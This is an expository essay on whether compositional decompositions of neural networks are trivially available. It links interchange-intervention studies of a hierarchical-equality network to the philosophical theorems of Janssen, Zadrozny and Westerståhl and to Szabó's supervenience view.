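# The triviality objection to compositional explanations of neural networks

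## What is a compositional decomposition of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers mostly do this by decomposition. They divide a network's computation into parts, work out what each part does, and give a rule by which the parts together produce the output. Philosophers of language have long treated sentences in much the same way, explaining a sentence's meaning by the meanings of its words and a rule for combining them. They have also long argued over whether we can learn anything about a language this way, and the same question applies to neural networks.

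### Layers, features and circuits

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. Each layer is a row of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and one layer's activations are the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, and after that the weights stay fixed.

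Two neurons can compute the absolute difference between two numbers, a and b. One computes ReLU(a − b) and the other ReLU(b − a), so their activations sum to |a − b|. This sum is zero exactly when a and b are equal, so a later neuron that checks for zero can test whether they are equal. The parts are easy to identify here because a person chose the weights instead of training the network to learn them.

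Interpretability researchers describe trained networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a sentence. Researchers also use the word for the internal state that represents the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing the two with philosophers' terms, calling the property the content and the internal state the vehicle. Early work took single neurons as the vehicles, while more recent work favours directions in the space whose coordinates are a layer's activations. A feature then corresponds to movement along one direction, and one neuron may contribute to many directions. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task.

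### The principle of compositionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states that the meaning of a complex expression is "fully determined by its structure and the meanings ...". Structure matters as well as words. For example, a "large horse painting" may be a painting of a large horse or a large painting of a horse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the usual mathematical reading, in which the meaning of the whole is a function of the structure and the meanings of the parts. A function is any pairing that gives each input exactly one output.

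Each term of the principle has a counterpart in a network:

| In a language | In a network |
|---|---|
| Complex expression | An input, such as a row of four shapes |
| Part | An intermediate step in the computation |
| Meaning of a part | The value that step takes on the given input |
| Way of combining the parts | The rule that leads from those values to the output |
| Meaning of the whole | The output |

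One weakness of the analogy with language is that it is an open question whether a network's neurons and layers are anything like words. English speakers can mostly tell where one word ends and the next begins, and grammar groups the words into phrases.

### A worked example

Psychologists have long tested relational reasoning with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is true if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and false if one pair matches and the other does not. *The obvious solution*, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) presents as a small logic circuit, takes three comparisons. With the objects as A1 to A4:

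B1 = same(A1, A2)
B2 = same(A3, A4)
C = same(B1, B2)

A network has to receive each object as a list of numbers. The version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses four numbers per object, so the network receives sixteen numbers for the four objects. Two objects are the same only if all four of their numbers match.

For example, if the input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), B1 is true because the first two shapes match, and B2 is false because the last two do not. C is false because B1 and B2 differ.

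An intervention sets one of the network's internal values and then runs the rest of the computation with it. An interchange intervention takes that value from a run on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) pairs the input above, called the base, with a source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). On the source, B1 is false, B2 is true and C is false. The intervention runs the base with its B1 replaced by the source's. B1 becomes false, B2 stays false, and C becomes true. Both inputs give false without the intervention, so a network that merely reproduced either of those outputs would fail this test.

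To try it on a network, researchers overwrite the activations that supposedly carry B1 with the activations from the source and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. There are only two possible answers, so a single success could be luck. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the share that come out right, called the interchange intervention accuracy. A guess unrelated to the network scores about 50 per cent on this task.

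### Three different claims

Suppose someone says that a network solves hierarchical equality by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results. They could be making any of three claims. The *functional claim* is that the mapping from inputs to outputs can be written as same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)). The *realisation claim* is that some of the network's internal states play the roles of B1 and B2, and that its output depends on them as C does. The *explanatory claim* is that these parts explain what the network does, for instance why it can handle objects that were not in its training data.

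The functional claim holds for anything that gets the answers right, so it does not settle how the network computes them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality and considered two alternatives to the three-comparison circuit. One works out only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the last step. The other stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, so we cannot use the network's perfect accuracy to determine which one it implements. Training also doesn't always find the solution a person would think of. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic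 of a clock face, by using a Fourier transform, a technique for splitting signals into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

One way to make the realisation claim true is to build the parts into the network. The model in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) takes a network that has already learned simple equality and applies the same weights three times, once for each comparison. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues choose a network's weights by hand so that four neurons in the first hidden layer carry B1 and another four carry B2. Three shapes in four positions make 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source, and they confirm in code that the network and circuit agree under these swaps. They add that if one trains the same network instead, looking at the weights gives no insight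 into whether it implements the circuit.

Swaps can supply the missing evidence, but even a perfect result may leave a part mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, on a task that depends on whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". The swap results perfectly matched a variable for the entailment relation. But the representation that seemed to encode the relation could be split, with almost no loss, into two representations of which words were present, so BERT had to compute the relation later. The equality network's representation of B1 did not split this way, and an attempt to find the first object's identity in it did no better than chance. The label "same" is therefore much better supported in the equality network than the label "entails" is in BERT.

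### Why the functional claim is cheap

Three shapes give nine possible first pairs and nine possible second pairs. We can number each set from 1 to 9, treat the two numbers as the parts, and combine them using a table with 81 cells, 45 of which hold "true" and 36 "false". This decomposition is correct on every input and, like the original, consists of two parts and a rule. But the same method would work for a task whose 81 answers were chosen by coin toss, because the table just lists the answer for every combination of pairs.

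The same trick works in language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary French in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. These meanings are unrelated, even where the sentences share words. A function from words and structure to meanings still exists, because the list itself assigns one meaning to each combination of words and structure.

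Requiring that the parts be real pieces of the network rules out the table, unless the network happens to contain it, but still allows a decomposition into layers and neurons. Every network is by construction a composition of layers, and every layer is a collection of neurons, so this decomposition is exact and the network realises it perfectly. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues remark in *Causal Abstraction*, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but these facts do not produce understanding.

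A person can understand every part of a system and every connection between the parts without understanding the whole. For example, an engineer may know how a transistor switches current, how transistors make up a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, yet still not know what is going on inside the trained network. This is a problem for any plan to explain a large network by assigning one circuit to each of thousands of researchers, since fitting the pieces back together may be most of the work.

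The architecture's own components also seem to be the wrong parts for a decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated features, as do attention heads, the components that move information between words in language models. Some representations also appear to spread over several layers. The equality network is a small example of the same problem. When Geiger and colleagues searched it for groups of neurons that could stand in for B1 and B2, the best grouping reached an interchange intervention accuracy of only 60 per cent. They then allowed the parts to be directions that span several neurons, and found a set that reached 100 per cent.

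Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, into directions or anything else. Biologists explain an organism at the level of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps them understand the network, predict its behavior and intervene on it. This seems right for decompositions at different levels, since a coarse account and a fine one can both be true. It is less satisfying when two decompositions at the same level disagree about what a part does.

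### Nefdt's puzzle

In *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, the philosopher Ryan Nefdt (2020) raises the problem of parts for networks that process language. He writes that compositionality requires meaningful parts, and that anyone who wants to know the meaning of a whole through its parts must be able to identify those parts. He distinguishes three things that people call compositional. A process is compositional if it builds the whole out of the meanings of the parts. A state is compositional if it can be divided into meaningful parts, however it came about. An outcome is compositional if the output has the right form, whatever produced it.

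A person can understand a sentence that has parts without working out its meaning from them. Nefdt adapts the example of a child, Arthur, who knows "This is an apple" and knows to say "Rain is falling" when it is raining, but who cannot make sense of "This apple is falling". Arthur may even notice that the sentence about rain has parts, but he did not arrive at its meaning by combining them.

Nefdt argues that we do not know which parts of the input a deep network treats as meaningful, and that this uncertainty grows with each layer because each layer's output is the next one's input. The usual tests check whether a network gives correct answers on new sentences, but neither success nor failure shows whether the process behind the answers is compositional. It may therefore be impossible to tell whether a network is compositional in the sense that interests linguists, even if it is.

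Part of this rests on a weak premise about backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Nefdt says that because of backpropagation, one could stop the computation, look at its state and still see no clear path to the end. That fairly describes a network in training, but once training is over the weights are fixed, and researchers can read or overwrite any activation. The harder problem remains of how to tell which of the countless ways to group those activations pick out the meaningful parts. Nefdt suggests training different networks on the same data and looking for structure that they share, partly by removing components and measuring the effect.

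The later work on hierarchical equality is a partial answer, since it located B1 and B2 inside a trained network and tested them by intervention. However, it started with the circuit and searched for a description of the activations that would fit the circuit, an approach that belongs to the wider theory of causal abstraction. Such a search is informative only to the extent that the descriptions it may try are restricted.

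According to the triviality objection, every function has a compositional decomposition if we can choose the parts and their values freely, so saying that a network has one gives no information about that network. Theorems about language establish the analogous result for meanings.

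## Can every function be made compositional, and does that make the principle empty?

One can make any assignment of meanings compositional by changing either the grammar or the meanings. Logicians and linguists have proved this in several ways since the 1980s, and some concluded that the principle of compositionality has no content. The proofs are short, and most of the disagreement is over what each one changes.

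### The definition and the substitution test

The formal definition goes back to the logician Richard Montague, who in 1970 treated grammar as a kind of algebra. A grammar contains rules that join expressions into longer ones. Suppose F is a rule that joins k expressions, and m is the meaning function, which assigns a meaning to every expression. Then m is compositional for F if there is a function G such that, whenever F can join the expressions e1 to ek,

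m(F(e1, …, ek)) = G(m(e1), …, m(ek))

The left side joins the expressions and then looks up the meaning of the result, while the right side looks up the meanings of the parts and then combines them. G takes only meanings as input, so replacing an expression with a synonym doesn't change G's output. If every rule of the grammar has such a G, then m is compositional, and mathematicians call it a homomorphism from the syntax to the meanings.

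Whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the numbers in it are odd or even, so the map from numbers to "odd" and "even" is a homomorphism for addition. The map from a number to its number of digits is not a homomorphism for addition, because knowing how many digits two numbers have isn't always enough to tell how many digits their sum has. For example, 1, 5 and 7 each have one digit, but 5 + 1 has one digit and 5 + 7 has two.

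Digit count fails to be compositional because we swapped one number for another with the same digit count and the digit count of the total changed. *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl, 1998) shows that this test is general, since m is compositional exactly when swapping parts for others with the same meanings never changes the meaning of the whole. If G exists, such a swap gives G the same input and therefore the same output. Conversely, suppose that no such swap changes the meaning of a whole. Then we can define G for a list of meanings by picking any expressions with those meanings, joining them, and taking the meaning of the result. The choice of expressions doesn't matter, so G has exactly one value for each list.

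This equivalence assumes that words with the same meaning can be used in the same places, which may not hold in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "likely" and "probable", which mean nearly the same thing, although "Jacques is likely to leave" is grammatical and "Jacques is probable to leave" is not.

Semanticists find failures of the test and learn from them. Westerståhl discusses a case from Groenendijk and Stokhof. The sentences "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they are synonyms if the meaning of a sentence is just the circumstances in which it is true. But when "He whistles" is added to each, "he" refers to the man in the park after the first sentence and to nobody after the second. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded with a dynamic semantics,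 in which the meaning of a sentence includes what it makes available for later pronouns to refer to.

### A toy language that fails

Consider a language with five expressions and one rule, which writes one expression after another. The meanings are numbers, but they could be anything:

m(a) = 1
m(b) = 1
m(c) = 2
m(ac) = 3
m(bc) = 4

The function m is not compositional, because a and b are synonyms but ac and bc differ in meaning. A function G that computed the meaning of each compound from the meanings of its parts would have to satisfy both G(1, 2) = 3 and G(1, 2) = 4, which is impossible.

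If b meant 5 instead of 1, the language would be compositional, with G(1, 2) = 3 and G(5, 2) = 4. A language with an injective meaning function is always compositional, because no two expressions share a meaning and so there are no synonyms to swap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could therefore make a language compositional just by removing a few redundant words. Deleting b and bc from the toy language does this, but doesn't change the relation between the meanings of a, c and ac.

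### Changing the grammar

Theo Janssen was the first to prove a general result, and his method was to change the syntax. In the toy language we can replace the single rule with two. Rule 1 joins a and c, and rule 2 joins b and c. Each rule may have its own function on meanings, so we set G1(1, 2) = 3 and G2(1, 2) = 4. Every expression keeps its spelling and its meaning. The conflict is gone because ac and bc no longer come from the same rule. (Rule 1 must not apply to b and c as well, or the conflict returns.)

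Janssen proved that if an algorithm could list a language's strings, then whatever those strings mean, some grammar with a compositional semantics gives them those meanings, though it may need extra expressions. Westerståhl objects that the theorem ignores any structure the language already had. Even if the strings come from a natural grammar, the grammar in the proof need not resemble it, and without a given structure we can't ask whether the language is compositional. Replacing the grammar in this way is like claiming that "Sally sweats" and "Sally perspires" have different grammatical structures, with no evidence except that this would save a theory. The linguist Kracht also accepts Janssen's proof but argues that the notion it shows to be trivial does not match our intuitions about compositionality.

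### Changing the meanings

Johan van Benthem kept the syntax and the meanings of the words. In the toy language, this fixes m(a) = m(b) = 1 and m(c) = 2, but we may choose any function G to combine them. If we choose addition, ac and bc both mean 3. A standard fact of algebra guarantees that any meanings for the words and any functions for the rules extend in exactly one way to the whole language, as long as each complex expression can be built in only one way. Van Benthem concluded that compositionality by itself puts no significant constraint on semantic theory.

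However, we lose the original meaning of bc. No choice of G gives 3 to ac and 4 to bc, so the algebra is no help if we are sure that bc means 4. Westerståhl points out that serious disputes about compositionality always involve such judgements about complex expressions. In the park example, speakers are sure that the two discourses differ.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument, in which the meaning of a complex expression is a bracketed list of the meanings of its parts. Then ac and bc both mean [1, 2]. This is compositional, but one cannot recover 3 and 4 from it. For the same reason, according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that one can work out when "this is my pet fish" is true from a list of the stereotypes of a pet and a fish.

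Westerståhl gives a method that keeps the grammar and loses no information. Pair each expression with its old meaning and call the pair its new meaning:

m′(a) = ⟨a, 1⟩
m′(b) = ⟨b, 1⟩
m′(c) = ⟨c, 2⟩
m′(ac) = ⟨ac, 3⟩
m′(bc) = ⟨bc, 4⟩

No two expressions have the same spelling, so m′ is injective and therefore passes the substitution test. The old meaning is still there as the second member of the pair. The construction works for every language and every meaning function, and the proof takes one line. Westerståhl offers it as deliberately silly, to show how little a result of this sort requires.

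### Zadrozny's functions

Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved a more striking version in 1994. He also keeps the grammar, but he replaces every meaning with a function. Write s.t for the expression s followed by t, and μ for the new meaning function. Zadrozny wants μ to have two properties:

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t))
μ(s)(s) = m(s)

In the upper equation, the value of s.t is the value of s applied to the value of t. In the lower equation, applying the new meaning of s to s itself gives the old meaning of s.

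We can write each new meaning as a table of pairs, with the input first and the output second. For the toy language the tables are:

μ(c) = {⟨c, 2⟩}
μ(ac) = {⟨ac, 3⟩}
μ(bc) = {⟨bc, 4⟩}
μ(a) = {⟨a, 1⟩, ⟨μ(c), μ(ac)⟩}
μ(b) = {⟨b, 1⟩, ⟨μ(c), μ(bc)⟩}

To combine a with c, we look up μ(c) in the table for a and find μ(ac). Applying μ(ac) to ac gives the old meaning, 3. The same steps for b and c give 4. The two results don't conflict because a and b now have different tables.

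We could write these tables out one after another because there are only finitely many expressions. Zadrozny's theorem allows any two expressions to combine, including an expression with itself. The table μ(a) then needs the entry ⟨μ(a), μ(a.a)⟩, so it has to appear inside itself. Ordinary set theory forbids this because its axiom of foundation rules out any set that contains itself, directly or through a chain of members. Zadrozny therefore uses a set theory with an anti-foundation axiom, which permits such sets, called non-well-founded sets or hypersets. This theory is consistent if ordinary set theory is.

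His proof then goes as follows:

1. For each expression s, introduce an unknown set Xₛ.
2. Write one equation for each unknown. Xₛ is to contain the pair ⟨s, m(s)⟩ and, for every expression t, the pair ⟨Xₜ, Xₛ.ₜ⟩.
3. Apply the solution lemma, a theorem about hypersets. If each unknown stands alone on the left of exactly one equation, the whole system has exactly one solution. For example, x = {x} has one solution, a set whose only member is itself.
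4. Let μ(s) be the solution for Xₛ. The pair ⟨μ(t), μ(s.t)⟩ ensures that applying μ(s) to μ(t) gives μ(s.t), and the pair ⟨s, m(s)⟩ ensures that applying μ(s) to s gives m(s).

The construction also requires that no table list the same input with two different outputs. Zadrozny discusses this only briefly, but it holds here because every table contains an entry for its own expression, so different expressions always have different tables. This makes μ injective, and it passes the substitution test for the same reason as Westerståhl's pairs.

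Zadrozny applies the method to the idiom "high seas". In an ordinary phrase such as "high wall", the word "high" refers to height, but "high seas" means the open sea. We can give "high" a table that maps "wall" to a high wall and "seas" to the open sea. The idiom is then compositional by the formal definition. One could even start from letters instead of words, so that the meaning of every sentence would be a function of the meanings of its letters. Requiring the meaning function to be computable does not rule out such constructions, since Zadrozny shows that μ is computable whenever m is.

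Westerståhl sees no reason to use hypersets, because combining words is not circular. He gives a table of ordinary sets that lists the old meaning of each combination, together with an operation much like function application. Lappin and Zadrozny replied in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000) that this only imitates function application, and that a function which takes itself as input cannot be an ordinary set. They are right, but the definition of compositionality requires only that some G exist. They insist on function application because it is a stronger demand, and if one can always meet it, one can always meet the weaker demand, which the pairs already meet.

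| Construction | What it keeps | What it changes | Effect on the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen's | The strings and their meanings | The grammar | ac and bc come from different rules |
| Van Benthem's | The grammar and the word meanings | The meanings of complex expressions | ac and bc both mean G(1, 2) |
| Westerståhl's pairs | The grammar | Every meaning, though the old ones are recoverable | a and b become ⟨a, 1⟩ and ⟨b, 1⟩ |
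| Zadrozny's functions | The grammar | Every meaning, though the old ones are recoverable | a and b have different tables |

### Are the new values still meanings?

Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition of compositionality is "formally vacuous". Several philosophers replied that he had replaced m with another function, μ, rather than making m compositional. The toy language was defined so that a and b mean the same, but under μ they have different meanings.

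Westerståhl objects that the problem disappears for no interesting reason. The only reason given for thinking that a and b differ in meaning is that the equation then holds. Groenendijk and Stokhof also had to assign different meanings to two apparent synonyms, but they could point to what happens to the pronoun in the next sentence.

Kazmi and Pelletier (1998), in *Is Compositionality Formally Vacuous?*, make the point with an even simpler function, which maps every expression to itself. This function is compositional because joining the "meanings" is the same as joining the expressions. But a theory on which the meaning of a sentence is the sentence itself is not a theory of meaning. They think μ is no better, and that Zadrozny has at most given a compositional account of pointers to meanings.

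In *Compositionality as Methodology*, Dever (1999) divides the entries in each of Zadrozny's tables into a manifest part, which comes from the old meaning, and an occult part, which records how the expression combines with others. In the table for a, the manifest part is ⟨a, 1⟩ and the occult part is ⟨μ(c), μ(ac)⟩. If we change the old meaning of a from 1 to 100, combining a with c still leads to μ(ac), and from there to 3. We could change the old meaning of every word without affecting the result of any combination. This seems to me the most damaging of the objections, because a compositional explanation is supposed to trace the meaning of a whole to what its parts mean, and in Zadrozny's construction the old meanings of the parts have no effect on the meaning of the whole.

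Lappin and Zadrozny answer that the old meanings are preserved, since applying μ(s) to s returns m(s). They see nothing suspicious in turning meanings into functions, which semanticists call type raising and have done since Montague, for instance when they let a proper name denote a set of sets instead of a person. They also reject the comparison with the function that maps every expression to itself, because recovering the meanings from that function's values requires already having m.

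Lappin and Zadrozny distinguish two senses of synonymy. Two expressions may have the same meaning intuitively, or they may be interchangeable in every larger expression without changing its meaning. In the toy language, a and b are synonyms only in the intuitive sense. By the substitution test, no compositional function can give a and b the same value while giving ac and bc different values. Lappin and Zadrozny therefore argue that the critics are adding a requirement that was never part of the definition.

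They also prove that a version of μ respects synonymy, where expressions count as synonymous if they are interchangeable. This version uses an end marker, $, which works like a full stop. Each table now contains ⟨$, m(s)⟩ instead of ⟨s, m(s)⟩, so two expressions no longer have different tables just because they are spelled differently. If two expressions are interchangeable, their equations differ only in the names of the unknowns, and since the system of equations has only one solution, the two tables must be the same.

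The version with the end marker has a flaw, however. Suppose the toy language is reversed so that c comes first, with m(ca) = 3 and m(cb) = 4. Nothing can follow a or b, so both have the table {⟨$, 1⟩}. The table for c then pairs this single input with two different values, μ(ca) and μ(cb), so it is not a function.

Lappin and Zadrozny's proof fails, but a simpler construction without hypersets establishes their conclusion. Let the new meaning of an expression be its old meaning together with the set of all expressions interchangeable with it. If s is interchangeable with s′, and t with t′, then s.t is interchangeable with s′.t′, because we can make the two swaps one at a time. This function therefore passes the substitution test, lets us recover the old meanings, and gives interchangeable expressions the same value.

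But recoverability is a weak requirement, as Westerståhl's pairs show, and the reply does not answer Dever's point that the old meanings play no role. Lappin and Zadrozny do establish that a compositional account of the toy language requires giving up some judgement about it. Either a and b differ in meaning, or ac and bc have the same meaning, or different rules build ac and bc. Compositionality alone does not determine which judgement to give up.

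### Restricting the functions

Zadrozny proposed strengthening the principle by requiring that the functions that combine meanings belong to some restricted class. He called a semantics that meets this condition systematic. His main example is the ordinary numerals. One grammar builds 725 by writing the digit 5 after the numeral 72, and the value is 10 × 72 + 5. The same polynomial works for every numeral. Another grammar builds 725 by writing 7 in front of 25. Under this grammar, the 7 contributes 700 in 725 but only 70 in 75.

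Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right result for this second grammar. If the digit in front is 1, the polynomial would have to add 10 to every numeral from 0 to 9, 100 to every numeral from 10 to 99, 1,000 to every numeral from 100 to 999, and so on. But a polynomial that adds a constant amount over a long enough stretch of numbers adds that amount everywhere.

The grammar fails for a more basic reason. It can build 105 only by writing 1 in front of 05, so it has to allow leading zeros. The numerals 5 and 05 have the same value, but writing 1 in front of them gives 15 and 105. As in the toy language, then, no function of the two values, polynomial or not, can give the value of the whole numeral.

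Zadrozny's other example has the same feature. He asks whether "a or (b and c)" could have the truth value that we normally give to "(a or b) and c". Let a be true. The whole must then be true when b is false and c is true, and false when b is true and c is false. But "b and c" is false in both cases, so the parts have the same truth values and the whole does not. We can make either example compositional if we let functions serve as meanings. Deciding that numerals mean numbers and sentences mean truth values is enough to exclude both examples, without the restriction to polynomials.

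Requiring the function to be simple does matter for functions that pass the substitution test only because there are no synonyms, such as the table of 81 coin tosses. Any such table is a function, but few are simple functions. Zadrozny notes that with polynomials of degree 1, three values are enough to fix the meanings in the grammar that writes the new digit last. If 10, 11 and 20 mean ten, eleven and twenty, the rule must be 10 times the value of the preceding numeral, plus the new digit, and this gives the value of every other numeral. Allowing polynomials of unlimited degree doesn't help, because one of them will fit any finite set of values.

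Zadrozny leaves open which class of functions is right for a natural language. Polynomials suit numerals, but a grammar of nouns and verbs needs a different class. Most semanticists rely on type raising for all but the simplest sentences, and if type raising is unlimited, his theorem applies again.

### What has to be settled first

Janssen did not think his theorem made compositionality empty. In a 1997 passage quoted in *Is Compositionality an A Priori Principle?* (Cohnitz, 2005), he writes that the challenge is to obtain a compositional semantics, not to prove that one exists. The theorems start from a meaning assignment that somebody has already worked out, so they don't help in finding one. Janssen concludes that compositionality is a good method for building theories of meaning, not an empirical claim about languages.

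Cohnitz finds this only partly convincing. There is a recipe for turning any given meanings into compositional ones, and Westerståhl's pairs are an instance of it. The fact that we can always satisfy a principle is also no reason to adopt it as a method. If every theory in physics had a counterpart with some feature, that alone would be no reason to prefer theories with that feature. In Cohnitz's view, the principle has content because semanticists always start with evidence about what words mean, what sentences mean and how the grammar builds sentences. A proof that lets them discard any of this evidence does not apply to their problem.

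Barbara Partee had made the general point in 1984 that a natural language can be described compositionally if the syntax is free enough and the meanings are rich enough, and that challenges to the principle come from its conflict with other well-motivated constraints. *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó 2008) illustrates such a conflict with the sentence "An ambassador was sent to every country". It can mean that one ambassador went to all the countries, or that each country received its own ambassador. Yet the sentence seems to have only one grammatical structure, and none of its words is ambiguous in a relevant way.

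Semanticists have tried three solutions, which closely resemble the repairs of the toy language. Some posit two grammatical structures, one of them invisible on the surface. Others give the phrases "an ambassador" and "every country" several related meanings of different types. A third group denies that the sentence is ambiguous and gives it one meaning that leaves the choice between the two readings open. Unlike the toy repairs, each of these proposals needs evidence. Szabó holds that they all need justification because they go against appearances.

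The theorems are correct, and they refute the idea that we learn something about a language just by hearing that it has some compositional semantics, but they do not refute the claim that a language is compositional under a particular grammar and particular meanings, if there is evidence for both that is independent of the wish to make the equation hold. This claim can be false, as the toy language shows. It may still be weaker than what philosophers want, since an unsystematic language without synonyms satisfies it, and Szabó has proposed requiring a single rule for all possible human languages.

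### The same test on a network

The substitution test carries over to networks with almost no change. Suppose someone claims that a network's output depends only on certain features of the input. For an input x, write f(x) for the output and φ1(x), …, φk(x) for the values of the features. The claim is that some function G satisfies

f(x) = G(φ1(x), …, φk(x))

By Westerståhl's argument, such a G exists exactly when no two inputs have the same feature values but different outputs, so finding one such pair refutes the claim that G exists. The toy language corresponds to a network with two inputs that both have feature values 1 and 2, but one has output 3 and the other has output 4.

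A network that solves hierarchical equality cannot depend only on whether A1 matches A2 and whether A2 matches A3. In both (triangle, triangle, square, square) and (triangle, triangle, square, triangle), A1 matches A2 and A2 does not match A3, but the correct answer is true for the first input and false for the second. The features B1 and B2, which record whether A1 matches A2 and whether A3 matches A4, determine the correct answer on all 81 inputs.

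Someone could try to rescue the failed proposal with any of the repairs. Following Janssen, they could say that the network processes the two inputs by different rules. That might be true if the inputs pass through different components, but they would have to show that this happens. They could also make the features more detailed until no two inputs share the same values, as we did when we numbered the possible pairs of shapes from 1 to 9. Or, like Zadrozny, they could describe an internal state by its later effects, for example as "the state that leads to the answer true when the second pair matches". With either of the last two repairs, the proposal would fit a network trained on random answers equally well.

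Speakers of a language can judge what its words mean as well as what its sentences mean, but for a network we observe the outputs and the researcher usually decides what an intermediate state stands for. Dever considered the equivalent case for language, in which only the meanings of sentences must stay the same, and showed that one can then always construct a compositional theory. In the toy language, for instance, we keep 3 and 4 and let b mean 5.

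Two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activations in a layer. When their activations differ, a description that can use every detail of the activations will pass the substitution test whatever the outputs are. The 2025 theorem that matches networks to algorithms depends on networks in which different inputs produce different activations. The substitution test can catch a mistake only if the researcher defines each feature in advance, precisely enough that two different inputs can share its value.

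## How does treating compositionality as supervenience answer the objection?

In the theorems, a language is compositional if some function maps the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole. Szabó thinks this condition is too weak. In *Compositionality as Supervenience* (2000), he proposed that the parts and their arrangement must determine the meaning of the whole in the same way in every possible human language. If two expressions from different languages have parts with the same meanings, arranged in the same way, then the expressions must also have the same meaning. This principle excludes some of the trivial constructions, but not Zadrozny's.

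### Functions and dependence

Szabó starts from an ambiguity in the phrase "is a function of". When we say that height is a function of age, we usually mean that height depends partly on age. In mathematics the phrase means only that a function exists, which doesn't require any dependence. Semantics textbooks mostly use the mathematical sense, which Szabó calls unreasonably weak.

One of his reasons comes from the way languages change. Suppose that a sentence has come to mean something completely different, and that we have no evidence of a change in the grammar. We would assume that one of its words had changed its meaning. The mathematical reading doesn't justify this assumption, because the old and new languages may each have their own function, and the two functions may differ only on this sentence.

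### Weak and strong supervenience

Supervenience has a weak and a strong form. Philosophers usually define the weak form by comparing things within one possible world, and the strong form by comparing them across worlds. For compositionality, languages take the place of worlds. M_L(e) is the meaning of an expression e in language L, and P_L(e) is the structure of e together with the meanings of its immediate parts in L.

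Weak: for every language L and all e, e′ in L, if P_L(e) = P_L(e′), then M_L(e) = M_L(e′)

Strong: for all languages L and L′, every e in L and every e′ in L′, if P_L(e) = P_L′(e′), then M_L(e) = M_L′(e′)

Weak supervenience is the substitution test applied to one language at a time. It holds when each language has its own function G from parts to wholes. Strong supervenience applies the test once to the pooled expressions of all the languages, so it holds only when the same G works for every language. Strong supervenience implies weak, because the pooled test also compares expressions within the same language.

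Two tiny languages, L1 and L2, satisfy the weak form but violate the strong one. Each has the expressions a, c and ac. In both, a means 1 and c means 2, but ac means 3 in L1 and 4 in L2. Each language satisfies the weak form because it has only one compound. The strong form requires a single function G for both languages, but no function can give both G(1, 2) = 3 and G(1, 2) = 4. The toy language with the synonyms a and b had the same conflict within one language.

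Szabó's example is Crypto-English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a language with the words and syntax of English in which two sentences, "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul", have traded meanings, along with all their synonyms. Everything else means what it means in English. If English is compositional in the weak sense, so is Crypto-English. To work out a meaning in Crypto-English, we undo the trade on the meanings of the parts, apply the English function, and redo the trade on the result. We need to undo the trade for longer sentences such as "It is false that elephants are grey", which keeps its English meaning although the sentence inside it has a new one.

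Intuitively, though, Crypto-English is not compositional. Nothing about elephants, greyness or the way the sentence joins them explains why the sentence is about Caesar. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that we can't exclude the language by requiring G to be easy to compute, because anyone who can compute meanings in English needs only one extra step to compute them in Crypto-English.

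### Which languages, and which base?

Anyone can define a Crypto-English, so strong supervenience is false if every definable language counts. Szabó therefore restricts the principle to possible human languages, roughly those that a child could learn as a first language. He holds that a child could learn at most one of English and Crypto-English this way. People could acquire the other only by learning the first and then adding a special translation rule for the sentence whose meaning differs.

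With this restriction, the principle is an empirical hypothesis. Finding one community whose children grew up speaking Crypto-English and another whose children grew up speaking English would refute it. This answers the charge that compositionality has no content, but the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the traditional arguments for compositionality support only the weaker principle. Those arguments appeal to people's ability to understand new sentences of their own language, which requires only that language's function.

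The answer also depends on the base, the facts on which the meaning of the whole is supposed to supervene. The usual wording mentions the meanings of the parts "and the way they are combined", and Szabó observes that "they" may refer to the parts or to their meanings. If it refers to the parts, the base contains only syntax and part meanings, and English and Crypto-English have the same base. If it refers to the meanings, the base also contains the rule for combining meanings. English and Crypto-English have different rules, so they can assign different meanings to the same complex expression without violating strong supervenience.

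Szabó shows how permissive this second reading is with a rule on which a coin flip decides whether "every man" ranges over the blue things or the red things. Nobody wants to allow such a rule, but excluding it requires restrictions on rules. Those restrictions then make the claim of compositionality substantive, and supervenience adds little.

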